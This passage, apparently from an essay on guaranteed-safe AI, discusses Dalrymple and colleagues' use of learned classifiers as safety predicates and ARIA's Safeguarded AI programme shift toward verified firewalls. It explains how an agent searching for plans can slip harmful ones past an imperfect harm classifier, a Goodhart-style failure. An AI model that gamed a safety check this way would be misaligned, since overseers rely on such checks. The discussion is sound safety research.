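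A trained classifier can supply the label instead, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that contain neural networks as predicates. A proof then shows that the system never enters a state the classifier flags. To conclude that the system never causes harm, we also need to know that the classifier flags every harmful state the system can reach. As with learned world models, a low average error is not enough when the system searches for plans that pass. If a classifier misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and an agent tries a thousand harmful plans with independent errors, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that works well in normal situations may fail once a system optimises against it.

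They offer several replies:

- Engineers can choose conditions that are sufficient for safety without being necessary.
- It may be possible to define safety for a whole system when nobody can define correctness for its parts. For a self-driving car, one can state that it must not collide with anything, but not what it means to classify every image correctly.
- Some useful requirements are easy to state, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.
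- Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and better AI will help people write and criticise specifications.

The first three replies avoid the word "harm" instead of defining it, and the theorems apply in full wherever those replies do. The comparison with other approaches is fair, but it doesn't provide the missing labels. A company that trains an AI on an imperfect measure of harm can correct the measure when problems appear, but a proof about the wrong label may give people a reason to stop looking for problems.

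Since 2025, the main programme in this field, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards requirements that are easier to state. It is run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. In May 2026, Ammann's new thesis for the programme, in *Safeguarded AI*, made cybersecurity the initial focus for applications. The reasons given were the speed of AI progress and the shrinking chance of a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The change also makes the labelling problem easier to avoid, although this was not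 a stated reason. For example, "the firewall forwards a message only if the sender is authenticated" is a universal safety property, and software can determine both labels.

Ammann still wants specifications that cover harm, for example as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Such a bound can carry over to the real system if engineers subtract the lower bound on harm without the AI from the upper bound with it. Suppose abstract models show that the probability of harm is between 1% and 3% with the AI and between 2% and 5% without it. The AI then adds at most 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. Subtracting the two upper bounds would give 3 − 5 = −2, wrongly suggesting that the AI reduces the risk by 2 points.

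Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also seeks ways for the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable.
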